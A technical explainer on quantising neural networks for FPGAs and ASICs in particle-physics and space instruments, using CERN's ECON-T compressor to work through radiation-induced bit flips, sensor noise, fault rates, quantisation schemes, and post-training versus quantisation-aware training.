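# Neural-network quantisation on FPGAs and ASICs and its effect on robustness to noise and bit flips

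## Background: low-precision networks, the chips that run them, and what can disturb them

Quantisation means storing and computing a neural network's numbers with few bits, so that each number takes one of a small set of values. Engineers who build networks into scientific instruments quantise them because the chips in those instruments have little memory and the data arrive very fast. Detectors at CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC), for example, record collisions 40 million times a second. Many of these chips also receive noisy signals from sensors and work in radiation that flips stored bits. The number of bits per weight affects both the size of the circuit and how far the network's output moves when something disturbs its inputs or its memory.

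### A layer as a set of weighted sums

A neural network consists of layers, and a layer consists of neurons that all do the same simple calculation. A neuron multiplies each of its inputs x by a number, the weight w of that input, and adds up the products, usually with a constant b, the bias:

y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The neuron then applies an activation function to y. A common choice, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), returns y when y is positive and zero otherwise. The result is the neuron's activation, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Training sets the weights and biases, which then stay fixed during inference, when the trained network runs on new data.

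Software commonly stores these numbers in 32-bit floating point, which gives each number its own exponent, as in scientific notation, and so covers a very wide range. Chip designs for instruments mostly use fixed-point numbers, which are integers multiplied by a fixed power of two. With 8 bits and a factor of 1/128, the integer runs from −128 to 127 and the value from −1 to about 0.99. With 4 bits and a factor of 1/8, the integer runs from −8 to 7 and the value from −1 to 0.875. The gap between neighbouring values is called the step size (here 1/128 or 1/8), and the number of bits is called the bit width, or precision.

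The example below uses a neuron with inputs 1.0, 0.5 and 2.0, weights 0.70, −0.45 and 0.30, and no bias. Only the weights change format, and the inputs stay exact.

| Weight format | Stored integers | Weights in use | Weighted sum | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | none | 0.70, −0.45, 0.30 | 1.0750 | 0 |
| 8-bit fixed point | 90, −58, 38 | 0.7031, −0.4531, 0.2969 | 1.0703 | −0.0047 |
| 4-bit fixed point | 6, −4, 2 | 0.75, −0.50, 0.25 | 1.0000 | −0.0750 |

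The last column shows the rounding error, which is the difference between the original number and the nearest value the format can represent. Rounding changes a weight within the format's range by at most half a step, so the largest possible error is sixteen times as large in 4 bits as in 8. A weight outside the range can change by more. For example, this 4-bit format stores 1.2 as 0.875, its largest value.

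### FPGAs, ASICs and weights that stay on the chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose logic engineers can reconfigure after manufacture. Antunes and Podobas (2025), in *FPGA-Based Neural Network Accelerators for Space Missions*, describe it as a fabric of thousands or millions of lookup tables with programmable wiring between them. A lookup table is a small memory that returns a stored output for each combination of input bits. Engineers build a particular circuit by filling in the tables and setting the wiring. Schulte, Ramhorst and colleagues (2025) explain in *hls4ml* that arithmetic of any chosen bit width maps efficiently onto this low-level logic, so a designer can use 5 or 6 bits where a processor would offer only 8. Their paper describes hls4ml, the open-source tool many physicists use to translate trained networks into circuits.

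An application-specific integrated circuit (ASIC) is a chip built for one purpose, with a circuit fixed at manufacture. It needs less power than an FPGA for the same job. But designing one is slow, and most of the cost comes before the first chip exists, so an ASIC usually pays off only in high volumes, according to Gonski, Ott and colleagues (2026) in *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics*. Physicists typically turn to ASICs only when programmable hardware cannot meet the speed or power limit (Govorkova, García Pardiñas and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Low-Latency Machine learning on Radiation-Hard FPGAs with hls4ml*). An ASIC can still have weights that change. ECON-T, a data compressor for the CMS experiment at CERN, has permanent multipliers but keeps its weights in registers, small storage cells that operators can rewrite (*A reconfigurable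 neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression*, 2021).

How fast a network must run limits where its weights can be stored. *Architectural Implications of Neural Network Inference for High Data-Rate, Low-Latency Scientific Applications* (Weng, Redding and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an LHC sensor network with 2,000 weights of one byte each. New data arrive every 25 nanoseconds, so the circuit must read 2,000 bytes in that time, or 80 gigabytes per second. Ordinary external memory (DDR4) delivers about 20 gigabytes per second. It also takes 10 to 100 nanoseconds to respond, so even one request can use up all the available time. Memory on the chip responds in little more than a nanosecond and delivers terabytes per second, but it holds megabytes at most.

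The same group timed this network on several kinds of hardware. The ASIC took 25 nanoseconds and an FPGA took 37.5 nanoseconds in a best-case simulation, while a data-centre graphics processor needed about 10 microseconds for a single input and a general-purpose processor needed 1.8 milliseconds. An FPGA can also reach 25 nanoseconds if the network is small enough. Govorkova and colleagues got that figure by synthesising a one-layer encoder that turns 32 samples of a detector pulse into two numbers, using 64 weights of 10 bits each.

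Even a longer deadline of several microseconds does not let the designer fetch weights from outside the chip, because the input rate matters as well as the deadline. A pipelined circuit can spend microseconds on one input while new ones enter at tens of megahertz, and every input needs the weights. In *Design Rules for Extreme-Edge Scientific Computing on AI Engines*, Ma, Abarajithan and colleagues (2026) therefore treat pre-loaded, stationary weights as a requirement for this whole class of applications.

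This arrangement exposes some bits for much longer than others. The data cross the chip in nanoseconds or microseconds, but a weight may stay in the same cells for weeks. ECON-T is an extreme case because it finishes each inference in a single clock cycle and never holds activations in memory for longer than that. *Reliable edge machine learning hardware for scientific applications* (Baldi, Campos and colleagues, 2024) treats the weights as the only part of the network vulnerable to radiation faults.

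### Four disturbances that share the name "noise"

This literature uses the word "noise" too broadly. *Loss Landscape Analysis for Reliable Quantized ML Models for Scientific Sensing* (Baldi, Campos et al., 2025) counts quantisation itself as noise, along with corrupted inputs and perturbed weights. These three effects and a fourth, slow sensor drift, all behave differently over time.

| Disturbance | What it alters | In the next inference | Does averaging repeated readings help? | What removes it |
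|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounding error | Weights and activations | Identical for an identical input | No | A smaller step size; training can compensate |
| Input noise | The data | New and random | Yes, if repeats exist | A quieter sensor or link |
| Flipped weight bit | One weight, or a few | The same wrong weight | No | Rewriting the memory |
| Sensor drift | The relation between physical signal and data | Nearly the same shift | No | Recalibration or new weights |

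Rounding error is the only one of the four that a designer can know completely before the chip is built. The circuit rounds by a fixed rule, so the same input always gives the same output. If the 4-bit neuron above receives the same inputs a thousand times, it returns 1.000 every time, so averaging the results doesn't reduce the error. The hls4ml tool produces software that reproduces the circuit's arithmetic bit for bit. Baldi and colleagues report the addition of this software to the CMS experiment's simulation framework, where physicists can check an algorithm on millions of events.

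Input noise is random disturbance of the data before it reaches the network, caused by the sensor, the electronics or the transmission. Two standard models are Gaussian noise, which shifts every value a little, and salt-and-pepper noise, which forces a few randomly chosen pixels to their maximum or minimum. A bit flip in the incoming data also counts as input noise, because the error does not persist after that input is processed. Averaging N independent readings reduces the spread of Gaussian noise by a factor of √N, but a trigger, the system that decides immediately which particle collisions to keep, cannot do this because each collision can be read only once.

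Some of what looks like noise in a sensor is a fixed pattern that repeats in every reading. *Characterization of a 28 nm smartpixels ASIC With On-Chip ML* (2025) reports random noise equivalent to about 55 electrons of charge in a pixel chip with a built-in network, and a spread of about 78 electrons between the thresholds of different pixels. The spread is the larger of the two, and averaging over time does not reduce it, because a pixel with a high threshold has it in every reading.

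A single-event upset (SEU) occurs when one energetic particle flips a stored bit without lasting damage to the chip. The particle leaves a track of charge in the silicon, and if a memory cell collects more than a critical amount, its state changes. Kolasinski (1989), in *Effects of space radiation on electronic microcircuits*, defined the upset as a lasting but reversible change of state. The cell still works, but if it holds part of a weight, every inference uses the wrong weight until the cell is rewritten. An error Δw in a weight shifts the weighted sum by xΔw, where x is the input, so it has no effect when x is zero.

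The bit error rate (BER), the probability that any given stored bit is flipped, is the usual measure of how many bits are wrong. A network of 2,000 weights in 6 bits has 12,000 weight bits, so at a BER of 10⁻⁴ an average of 1.2 bits are wrong. In 8 bits, the same network would average 1.6. Because flips accumulate, a BER means little without the time since a good copy of the weights was last loaded. Most analyses also assume that bits flip independently. Bacellar, Chemudupati and colleagues (2026), in *From Arithmetic to Logic*, build their theory on this assumption but call it a first-order abstraction and warn that real faults can come in bursts. Ma and Bloom (2026), in *A Radiation-Hardened, Fault-Aware Quantized Neural Network That Self-Heals*, do not assume independence, and about a third of the particle strikes in their simulation flip several adjacent bits.

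The most common type of FPGA stores its configuration, meaning the contents of the lookup tables and the settings of the wiring, in static memory (SRAM) that radiation can alter. A bit flip there can silently change the circuit itself, which is worse than changing a weight, and the change lasts until the configuration is rewritten. Antunes and Podobas call this the dominant failure of such FPGAs in radiation, since configuration memory makes up the vast majority of the bits on the device. FPGAs that store their configuration in flash memory are largely immune to this failure, which is why Govorkova and colleagues chose one.

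Ageing, mechanical movement and changing conditions alter how a detector responds, and the distortions build up over time. This sensor drift involves no fault in the chip. Shekar, Weiss and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of the smartpixels classifier for different simulated sensor geometries*, simulated it for a small network that filters out uninteresting particle tracks inside a pixel detector. Accumulated radiation damage in the sensor changed the shape of the charge deposits, and the share of interesting tracks that the network kept fell by roughly 30 to 60 percentage points. Retraining the network and loading the new weights recovered nearly all of the loss. Reloading the old weights, which fixes a flipped bit, would not have helped, because those weights were intact but out of date. Bileska, Gerlach and colleagues (2026), in *Reconfigurable On-Chip AI for Particle Physics Detectors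 with Logic Neural Networks*, conclude that on-chip networks in such detectors must remain rewritable after installation.

### Robustness, and the question of where the sensitivity goes

A network is robust to a given disturbance if it loses little task performance under it. The loss is the score on clean data minus the score on the same data with the disturbance applied, or the increase in the score if the score measures error. A quantised network's clean score already includes the effect of rounding, since the network never runs without it.

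Robustness is different from accuracy on clean data. Suppose one filter correctly classifies 92% of clean events and 70% of noisy ones, while another correctly classifies 88% and 84%. The second is less accurate on clean data but more robust, so it is the better filter for a noisy detector. Robustness alone is not enough to judge a network, because one that gives the same answer to every input loses no accuracy under any disturbance but is useless. A robustness result also needs to state the disturbance as exactly as the score, since a network can do well when five random bits are flipped and badly when the five most damaging bits are flipped.

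Cutting a weight from 8 bits to 4 halves the number of bits that radiation can hit, but it removes the bits whose flips change the weight least. It is therefore not obvious whether lower precision makes a network less sensitive to flips or concentrates the sensitivity in the remaining bits. The first weight of the neuron above is 01011010 in 8 bits and 0110 in 4. Fixed-point formats usually give the leading bit a negative place value (two's complement), so flipping that bit takes the weight from 0.70 to −0.30 in the 8-bit version and from 0.75 to −0.25 in the 4-bit version, a change of exactly 1.0 in both. Flipping one of the next three bits changes the weight by 0.5, 0.25 or 0.125 in either version. Flipping any of the four bits that only the 8-bit version has changes it by at most 0.0625.

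The step from floating point to fixed point has a much clearer effect. In 32-bit floating point, one flip in the exponent can turn a weight of 0.70 into about 2.4 × 10³⁸. Fixed-point numbers have no exponent, so a flip can't change a value by more than the width of its range. Some of the disagreement about whether low precision protects a network comes from treating these two steps as one.

The effect of a flipped bit also depends on the trained network, because activation functions can hide an error and training can settle on weights that tolerate it. Bacellar and colleagues conclude that lower precision consistently improves resilience to flipped bits. Ma and Bloom agree that quantisation removes most of the catastrophic failures, but argue that it makes each remaining bit more significant, so a single upset is more likely to be critical. They add that a bit's place value doesn't reliably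 predict the damage from flipping it. A radiation study summarised in *The Weight of a Bit* (2026) provides evidence for both views. On an FPGA that recognised handwritten digits, a network with 1-bit weights produced 39% fewer erroneous outputs than its 32-bit counterpart, but 12% more of its errors were misclassifications. Baldi and colleagues (2025) flipped the most sensitive weight bits in two instrument networks, and found that lower precision made the ECON-T compressor more robust but a camera network for fusion plasmas less robust.

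## Writing down the noise, faults and limits of a deployment

Before choosing a bit width, engineers need to specify the deadline, the available chip area and power, the noise on the inputs, the rate at which radiation flips each stored bit, the time between memory rewrites, and the largest acceptable loss of scientific performance. ECON-T is a good example because its designers published most of these numbers and the CMS collaboration later tested the manufactured chips in a proton beam.

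### What ECON-T does in the CMS calorimeter

A calorimeter absorbs particles to measure their energy. CMS is replacing the calorimeters at both ends of its detector for the High-Luminosity LHC, an upgrade of the collider. Physicists simulate the upgraded collider with 200 simultaneous collisions at each beam crossing. The new calorimeter has more than six million channels, and the links out of the detector cannot carry data from all of them 40 million times a second.

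*A reconfigurable neural network ASIC for detector front-end data compression* (Di Guglielmo, Fahim and colleagues, 2021) describes how the ECON-T chip compresses data beside the sensor. Each hexagonal silicon module groups its channels into 48 "trigger cells" and reports each cell's energy as a 7-bit number, for a total of 336 bits per crossing. ECON-T compresses these to 48–144 bits, depending on how many links serve the module. A converter divides each cell's energy by the module's total and keeps 8 bits per cell. The network then applies eight small filters to the cells (224 weights, counting biases) and combines the filtered values into 16 outputs (another 2,064 weights). Each of the 2,288 weights has 6 bits, so the chip stores 13,728 weight bits.

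The network is one of five algorithms that CMS operators can select on the chip (Bergamin, Ceresa and colleagues, 2025, *ECON-T and ECON-D*). The default is a much simpler algorithm that transmits only the cells above a threshold (Mantilla Suarez, 2023, *Test results of ECON-D and ECON-T*). This default gives CMS a fallback and sets a minimum for the specification, since there is no reason to run a damaged network that preserves less information than the default does.

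### Deadline, area and power

| Limit on the network block | Allowed | 2021 design |
|---|---|---|
| Time between inputs | 25 ns | 25 ns |
| Total latency | 50 ns | 50 ns |
| Area | about 4 mm² | 3.6 mm² |
| Power | under 100 mW | 95 mW |

Other papers, including the one by Baldi and colleagues, give ECON-T's deadline as 25 nanoseconds, which is the time for the network alone. The converter uses the preceding 25-nanosecond clock cycle, so a module's data spend 50 nanoseconds in the block. A specification should therefore state which blocks share the deadline. It should also state which blocks a power figure covers, because the 95 milliwatts are for the network block, while Mantilla Suarez reports 380 to 450 milliwatts for the whole prototype chip.

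These limits also conflict. In an early estimate by Di Guglielmo and colleagues, a circuit that accepts a new input every clock cycle needed 1.14 mm² of logic, while one that accepts an input every eighth cycle could reuse its multipliers and needed only 0.70 mm². ECON-T cannot use the smaller circuit because collisions arrive every cycle. The same group estimates that an equivalent FPGA design would use 2.5 to 5 watts and take about 300 nanoseconds, far exceeding the limits.

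### Input noise and acceptable loss

Baldi and colleagues tested versions of the ECON-T network with 5% noise on the inputs. To reproduce a test like this, another engineer needs to know what the percentage refers to. An error of 5% of each reading, an error of 5% of full scale, and a random replacement of 5% of the cells are different disturbances, and a network could tolerate one and fail under another.

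Where the noise enters also matters. Because the converter divides by the module's total, an error in one high-energy cell shifts all 48 network inputs at once. Noise added independently to each cell after the converter does not reproduce this effect. The readings are also fairly coarse even without noise. Each 7-bit number has a 4-bit exponent and a 3-bit mantissa, and under the usual convention of an implied leading bit, rounding can change a reading by up to about 6%.

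The ECON-T designers measured the loss of performance with the energy mover's distance. This is the least work, calculated as energy multiplied by the distance it moves, needed to turn the decompressed energy pattern into the original. Moving a little energy to a neighbouring cell therefore adds much less to the total than moving the same energy across the module. The measure is only a proxy for the physics performance that ultimately matters to CMS, such as the resolution of a particle's energy. That performance depends on many modules together, and Di Guglielmo and colleagues left it outside their study.

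A limit such as "no more than 5% worse" also needs a baseline. Ma and Bloom trained networks so that software could repair their damaged weights, and in one case this training raised the error on undamaged weights by 11.8%. The error of a network of this kind would take years in low Earth orbit to rise 5% above its undamaged level, but that level is already more than 5% above the ordinary network's.

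### From particle flux to flipped weights

Engineers measure how easily a bit flips by its cross-section σ. They expose a chip to a known number of particles per square centimetre (the fluence), count the flips, and divide by the fluence and by the number of bits. The result is an area, and it works like the size of a target. The expected number of flips in service is then

flips = stored bits × σ × flux × time

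where the flux is the number of particles per square centimetre per second. Bergamin and colleagues report a preliminary σ of 2.0 to 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit for the flip-flops (one-bit storage cells) of the ECON chips, and a design limit of 3 × 10⁶ high-energy hadrons per square centimetre per second. With the upper value of σ, each bit flips at a rate of 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per second. The 13,728 weight bits together flip about 0.00103 times per second, which is one flip every 16 minutes or 89 a day.

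This estimate assumes that the weight registers behave like the flip-flops in the test and that nothing repairs them. The real chip keeps three copies of each weight bit and corrects them continually, so the estimate describes the hazard without that protection, not the chip's actual error rate.

Ma and Bloom give typical rates for other environments, and the same 13,728 bits would fare very differently there.

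| Environment | Flips per bit | Average time between flips in 13,728 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Airliner at 12 km | 4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour | 208 years |
| Low Earth orbit | 10⁻⁶ per day | 73 days |
| ECON-T at its design flux | 7.5 × 10⁻⁸ per second | 16 minutes |
| Reactor core | 0.1 per second | 0.7 milliseconds |

Where no one has measured σ for a chip, Ma and Bloom suggest about 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit for commercial memory, with a scatter of roughly a factor of ten. This agrees with measurements by Endres Forlin, Gürkaynak and colleagues, who found up to 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit in a newer, 28-nanometre processor under neutrons and protons.

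Quoting one flux for the whole detector would also be misleading. Mantilla Suarez gives the average ECON-T chip a lifetime fluence of 0.95 × 10¹⁴ hadrons per square centimetre, but about half of the chips receive only 0.02 × 10¹⁴ and a few in a thousand receive 12 × 10¹⁴. With the σ above, an unprotected bit would flip 2.4 times over the life of the average chip, 0.05 times in the low-fluence half, and 30 times in the most exposed chips. After several flips, a bit's value is essentially random.

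A bit flip affects fewer inputs when it hits passing data than when it hits a stored weight. By the same arithmetic, a data path with 13,728 flip-flops would also suffer a flip every 16 minutes, but each flip would spoil only one of the 39 billion inputs that arrive in that time. Di Guglielmo and colleagues therefore gave the weight registers, but not the data path, automatic correction.

The rate at which bits flip and the bit error rate the network can tolerate determine the maximum time between rewrites. Suppose tests showed acceptable performance up to a bit error rate of 10⁻⁴, or 1.4 wrong bits out of 13,728. At the design flux, an unprotected ECON-T would reach that level in 22 minutes, so operators would have to reload the weights at least that often. Loading a full set takes less than 50 microseconds.

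### Protons on the manufactured chips

CMS tested prototype and production versions of ECON-T and its sister chip ECON-D, which handles the full data from selected collisions. Over three campaigns with 217 MeV protons, the chips received a total fluence of 4.4 × 10¹⁴ per square centimetre, roughly four times the fluence expected in the calorimeter over its life. Bergamin and colleagues report no errors in the configuration registers and none that required a reset. Individual flip-flops did flip, and the team used these flips to measure σ, but voting between copies removed the errors. The beam was harsher than the detector will be in one respect, because the proton flux was at least 300 times the design flux, which made it more likely that two copies of a bit would flip before the chip could correct the first.

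A test that finds no errors does not rule out frequent errors in a system with tens of thousands of chips. In *ECON-T and ECON-D ASICs*, Babbar, Bergamin and colleagues (2023) report that ECON-D needed no reset over a fluence of 10¹⁴. From this they could conclude, at 95% confidence, only that all the chips in the calorimeter together would run for at least 13 minutes between resets. A specification should give an upper limit on the error rate of the whole system as well as the number of errors found in the test.

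The tests also showed that σ can vary within one memory. Babbar and colleagues report a higher upset rate in the last 100 of the 1,608 bytes that hold the network's weights in the ECON-T prototype. They saw no effect on operation and planned a design fix. The 2021 paper gave 1,716 weight bytes rather than 1,608. The difference changes the estimate above only from 16 minutes to 17, but it is a reason to recount the bits once the design is final.

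The direction of a flip also matters. Mantilla Suarez treats one ECON-D run separately because its flip-flops started at zero, and ones and zeros flip with different probabilities. In two's complement, the format most designs use, small positive weights consist mostly of zeros and small negative weights mostly of ones. A fault test that flips both with equal probability could therefore give misleading results about which weights are most affected.

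### When the flip changes the circuit

On an FPGA that keeps its configuration in static memory, the count of vulnerable bits includes the configuration bits as well as the weight bits, because a flip in the configuration can reroute a connection or alter an arithmetic unit. Libano, Rech and colleagues (2021), in *How Reduced Data Precision and Degree of Parallelism Impact the Reliability of…*, measured how often such faults reach the output at different precisions.

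They tested one small digit-recognition network at three precisions in a neutron beam at Los Alamos. All three versions had 95% accuracy, and the test used 100 images that each version classified correctly when undisturbed. They counted any change in the network's output as an error, even if the predicted digit was still correct.

| Precision | FPGA resources, relative to 32-bit | Output-error cross-section, relative to 32-bit |
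|---|---|---|
| 32-bit floating point | 100% | 100% |
| 16-bit floating point | about 60% | 78% |
| 8-bit integer | 36% | 28% |

Lower precision helped mainly because it made the circuit smaller, so the circuit depended on fewer configuration bits. Sensitivity was only loosely related to size, though, as the 16-bit version used 40% fewer resources but produced only 22% fewer errors. Whenever an output was wrong, the team ran the same image again, and the error never went away by itself, so every fault they saw was persistent.

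The paper also reports that the 8-bit version completed over six times as many fault-free executions as the 32-bit one. The smaller cross-section accounts for a factor of about 3.6, and faster execution accounts for the rest. The gain from speed does not carry over to a trigger, where collisions set the number of executions per second however fast the circuit is, so the cross-section is the better figure for a trigger. The same caution applies to the fully parallel design, which failed less often per execution than a serial one although its cross-section was up to a hundred times larger.

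The 39% reduction in errors for 1-bit weights mentioned in the background comes from an earlier study, *Understanding the Impact of Quantization, Accuracy, and Radiation on the Reliability of…* (Libano, Wilson and colleagues, 2020). Only the convolutional layers had 1-bit weights; the rest of the network stayed at full precision. The 39% is an estimate, not a beam result. The team injected about 11 million faults into the configuration memory, measured the fraction that changed the output, and multiplied it by the number of bits in use and the manufacturer's σ.

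In that study, the share of errors that were misclassifications rose from 26% to 38%. Errors overall fell by 39%, so the rate of misclassifications caused by radiation fell by only about 11%. Accuracy without faults dropped from 93% to 88%, which would outweigh the gain for most instruments. The 8-bit result is much stronger evidence for lower precision because it came with no loss of accuracy.

The manufacturer's σ for that FPGA, 2.67 × 10⁻¹⁶ cm² per bit for neutrons, is nearly a hundred times smaller than the proton figure for ECON-T. But an FPGA design uses so many configuration bits that they can still account for most of the flips. Ten million of them would flip about eight times as often as the whole ECON-T weight memory in the same flux. A specification for this type of FPGA therefore needs separate entries for weight bits and configuration bits, and the fraction of configuration flips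 that reach the output.

FPGAs with flash-based configuration remove that entry, which makes the weight memory easier to study. In *Shooting Neutrons at Neurons*, Nijsink, Endres Forlin and colleagues (2026) ran a spiking network, whose neurons communicate in brief pulses, on such a device in a neutron beam. They counted 492 flips in 262,144 bits of weight memory at a fluence of 1.18 × 10¹¹ neutrons per square centimetre, a cross-section of 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ cm² per bit. The network used only 10,240 of those bits, so 4% of the flips could have affected it, or about three an hour in the beam. Using the full memory size in the formula would have overstated the hazard 25 times.

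Accuracy held steady in runs of about 20 minutes but collapsed abruptly in two of six runs of about four hours. Flips in the weight memory should have lowered it gradually, so Nijsink and colleagues suspect faults elsewhere in the circuit. The long runs also had on-chip learning switched on, so the weights were changing for reasons besides radiation. These collapses are a reason to specify faults beyond the weight memory, even on a device whose configuration does not flip.

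### Bursts and the assumption of independence

The formula above gives the average number of flips but not how they are grouped. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) distinguishes single-bit upsets, in which a particle changes one bit, from multiple-bit upsets, in which it changes several. Smaller transistors make multiple-bit upsets more common because one track of charge can cover more cells. Ma and Bloom cite simulations in which 29.1% of upsets in 45-nanometre memory affected more than one cell, compared with 38.5% in 32-nanometre memory.

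In their own fault model, 33% of strikes flip a burst of adjacent bits and the rest flip a single bit. The probability of a burst of m bits is proportional to m⁻²·². The average strike flips 2.65 bits, and bursts account for three quarters of all flipped bits.

This changes what a given bit error rate means. In the example with 22 minutes between rewrites, the average was 1.4 flips per interval. If flips are independent, about 25% of intervals have none. If they come in Ma and Bloom's bursts, the same average corresponds to only about half a strike per interval, so 60% of intervals have none and the others suffer more damage. A burst can also change one weight more than any single flip can. In the 4-bit format from the background, flipping the first three bits of 0110 changes the weight from 0.75 to −1.0.

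The memory layout determines whether a burst affects one weight or several. Manufacturers often interleave the bits of different words, so physically adjacent bits belong to different numbers. A specification that covers bursts should therefore give the layout and state whether σ refers to particle strikes or flipped bits, because in this model the two counts differ by a factor of 2.65.

The assumed share of strikes that cause bursts can determine which protection looks best. Ma and Bloom compared their software repair with a standard error-correcting code that fixes one flipped bit per word, measuring how long each could go between rewrites before the network's error grew by 5%. The repair lasted 0.75 times as long as the code when 10% of strikes caused bursts, 1.16 times as long at 33%, and 1.31 times as long at 40%.

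Whether bit flips are independent matters most for designs that store several copies of each bit. According to Mantilla Suarez, the ECON chips compare the three copies of each bit and correct them every 6.4 microseconds. If flips were independent, two copies of the same weight bit would flip within one interval about once in 20 million years per chip at the design flux. If one strike in a million flipped two copies of the same bit, this would happen about once in ten years.

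## Quantising the network and counting its hardware cost

After writing down the limits, engineers choose a number format, train the network to work in it, and check that the resulting circuit fits. These steps also determine where the network's bits are stored on the chip and what happens when a disturbance pushes a value out of range.

### Scale, zero-point, rounding and clipping

A uniform quantiser turns a real number x into an integer q, and the circuit reads that integer as an approximation x̂:

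q = clip(round(x / s) + z, q_min, q_max)

x̂ = s × (q − z)

The scale s is the step size, and the zero-point z is the integer that represents the value zero. Clipping replaces an integer outside the allowed range with the nearest endpoint. With b bits, the range is −2^(b−1) to 2^(b−1) − 1 for signed integers and 0 to 2^b − 1 for unsigned ones. Fixed-point numbers are the special case in which z is zero and s is a power of two.

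The table below shows the weights 0.70, −0.45, 0.30 and 0.10 quantised to 3 bits in four ways. The last column gives the root-mean-square error over the four weights.

| Scheme | s | z | Stored integers | Weights in use | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Symmetric, largest weight sets s | 0.2333 | 0 | 3, −2, 1, 0 | 0.700, −0.467, 0.233, 0 | 0.061 |
| Power of two | 0.25 | 0 | 3, −2, 1, 0 | 0.750, −0.500, 0.250, 0 | 0.066 |
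| Power of two, too small | 0.125 | 0 | 3, −4, 2, 1 | 0.375, −0.500, 0.250, 0.125 | 0.167 |
| Affine | 0.1643 | 3 | 7, 0, 5, 4 | 0.657, −0.493, 0.329, 0.164 | 0.046 |

In the affine scheme, dividing the third weight, 0.30, by the scale of 0.1643 gives 1.83, which rounds to 2. Adding the zero-point of 3 gives the stored integer 5, which the circuit treats as 0.1643 × (5 − 3) = 0.329. The affine scheme has the smallest error because it spreads all eight integers between the lowest and the highest weight, while part of the symmetric scheme's range covers negative values below the lowest weight.

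Chip designers still mostly prefer power-of-two scales. Multiplying by a power of two only moves the binary point, which costs no logic, while an arbitrary scale needs a real multiplication to convert each layer's result. A zero-point adds more work. If the inputs have scale s_x and no zero-point, the weighted sum becomes

s × s_x × (Σ q·q_x − z·Σ q_x)

so the circuit must also add up the inputs and multiply that total by z. A scale held in memory is also one more target for radiation, and a flip there changes every weight that shares it.

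In the third row of the table, the small scale represents the three smaller weights well but clips 0.70 to 0.375. Von Berg, Datres and colleagues (2026), in *Scale Sensitivity in Low-Bit Post-Training Quantization*, split the error into a rounding part, which grows with s, and a clipping part, which shrinks as s grows. They prove that exactly one scale minimises the total error for normally distributed weights. In tests on five language models, the rule for choosing the scale made a large difference at 2–3 bits and almost none from 6 bits upwards.

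The common rule of letting the largest weight set the scale does badly at 2 bits because it rounds most weights to zero. Among 1,000 normally distributed weights, the largest is typically about 3.4 standard deviations from zero. A symmetric 2-bit quantiser has only the values −s, 0 and s, so if s is 3.4 standard deviations, it rounds everything within 1.7 standard deviations to zero, which is about nine tenths of the weights. Power-of-two scales can also fit poorly, since the nearest one can differ from the best scale by a factor of up to √2. At 6 bits, as in ECON-T, this should matter little.

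### Rounding after training, and training with rounding

Post-training quantisation (PTQ) applies the quantiser to a trained network. It needs at most a small calibration set, a sample of typical inputs used to measure how large the activations become. More elaborate versions round each weight up or down so as to change the layer's outputs as little as possible.

Quantisation-aware training (QAT) keeps a full-precision copy w of each weight alongside its rounded value Q(w). Each training step computes the gradient of the loss L with the rounded weights but applies the update to the full-precision copy:

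w ← w − η ∇L(Q(w))

where η is the learning rate. Rounding is a staircase function, so its true derivative is zero almost everywhere, and ordinary gradient descent would never move a weight. QAT uses 1 in place of that derivative, a substitution known as the straight-through estimator. Small updates then build up in the full-precision copy until it crosses a rounding threshold and the rounded weight jumps by one step.

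Li, Ma and Cui (2026), in *Understanding Quantization-Aware Training*, explain why this recovers accuracy that further ordinary training does not. They picture the trained weights in a nearly flat basin with steep walls. One of their examples has two weights, x and y, and the loss

L = ½(x + u)² + (μ/2) × max(|y| − r, 0)²

where u, μ and r are constants. The loss does not depend on y while |y| is below r, and it rises steeply beyond that. Take r = 0.3, μ = 10, a step size of 0.5 and a trained value of y = 0.28. Rounding moves y to 0.5, which is up the wall, although the grid point at zero lies safely in the basin. More full-precision training does not help, because the gradient at 0.28 is zero. QAT measures the gradient at 0.5 instead, where it is 10 × (0.5 − 0.3) = 2. With a learning rate of 0.01, two updates bring the full-precision copy to 0.24, which rounds to zero.

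The same picture shows how Hessian-based PTQ methods can go wrong. The Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights, measures how sharply the loss curves. Inside the basin it is close to zero in the y direction, so these methods assume that a move in y leaves the loss unchanged and cannot detect the wall.

Li and colleagues tested this on image classifiers with quantised weights and full-precision activations. They trained each network for 180 epochs (passes through the training data), then for 20 more using either QAT or ordinary training followed by PTQ, so QAT had no advantage in training time. Both versions used the same quantisation method to set the grid.

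| Network | Weight bits | QAT | More training, then PTQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20 | 2 | 87.92% | 84.51% |
| ResNet-20 | 3 | 91.19% | 91.08% |
| ResNet-20 | 4 | 91.75% | 91.87% |
| ResNet-56 | 2 | 90.50% | 89.07% |
| ResNet-56 | 3 | 92.80% | 93.04% |
| ResNet-56 | 4 | 93.42% | 93.46% |

QAT is clearly better than extra training followed by PTQ at 2 bits, but the two are about equal at 3 and 4 bits. The bit width at which the gap closes depends on the network. For DeiT-Tiny, a small transformer, QAT was still ahead at 3 bits, with 66.60% against 56.73%. The theory covers only the neighbourhood of a trained solution and leaves out the rounding of activations, which instrument networks also need.

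PTQ can fail at much higher precision when the activations are quantised too. *Real-Time Plasma State Prediction via FPGA-Accelerated Quantized Recurrent Probabilistic Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network in 16-bit fixed point, with a range of −32 to 32 and a step of about 0.001. Copying the trained weights into this format gave a mean squared error of 1.469, about 60 times the full-precision error of 0.024. After QAT, the error was 2.8% above the full-precision value. The network is recurrent (it feeds its own results back in), so either accumulated rounding errors or values outside the range could have caused the failure.

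*Neural Network Quantization by Learning Low-Loss Subspaces* (Protsenko, Kharkevich and colleagues, 2026) notes that the substitute gradient in QAT can bias the updates and make training unstable, and that a network trained for one bit width often loses accuracy at another. With QAT, it is therefore best to settle the format before the final training run. The paper proposes training a line segment of good weights instead, at least one quantisation step long, so that its midpoint stays on the segment when rounded.

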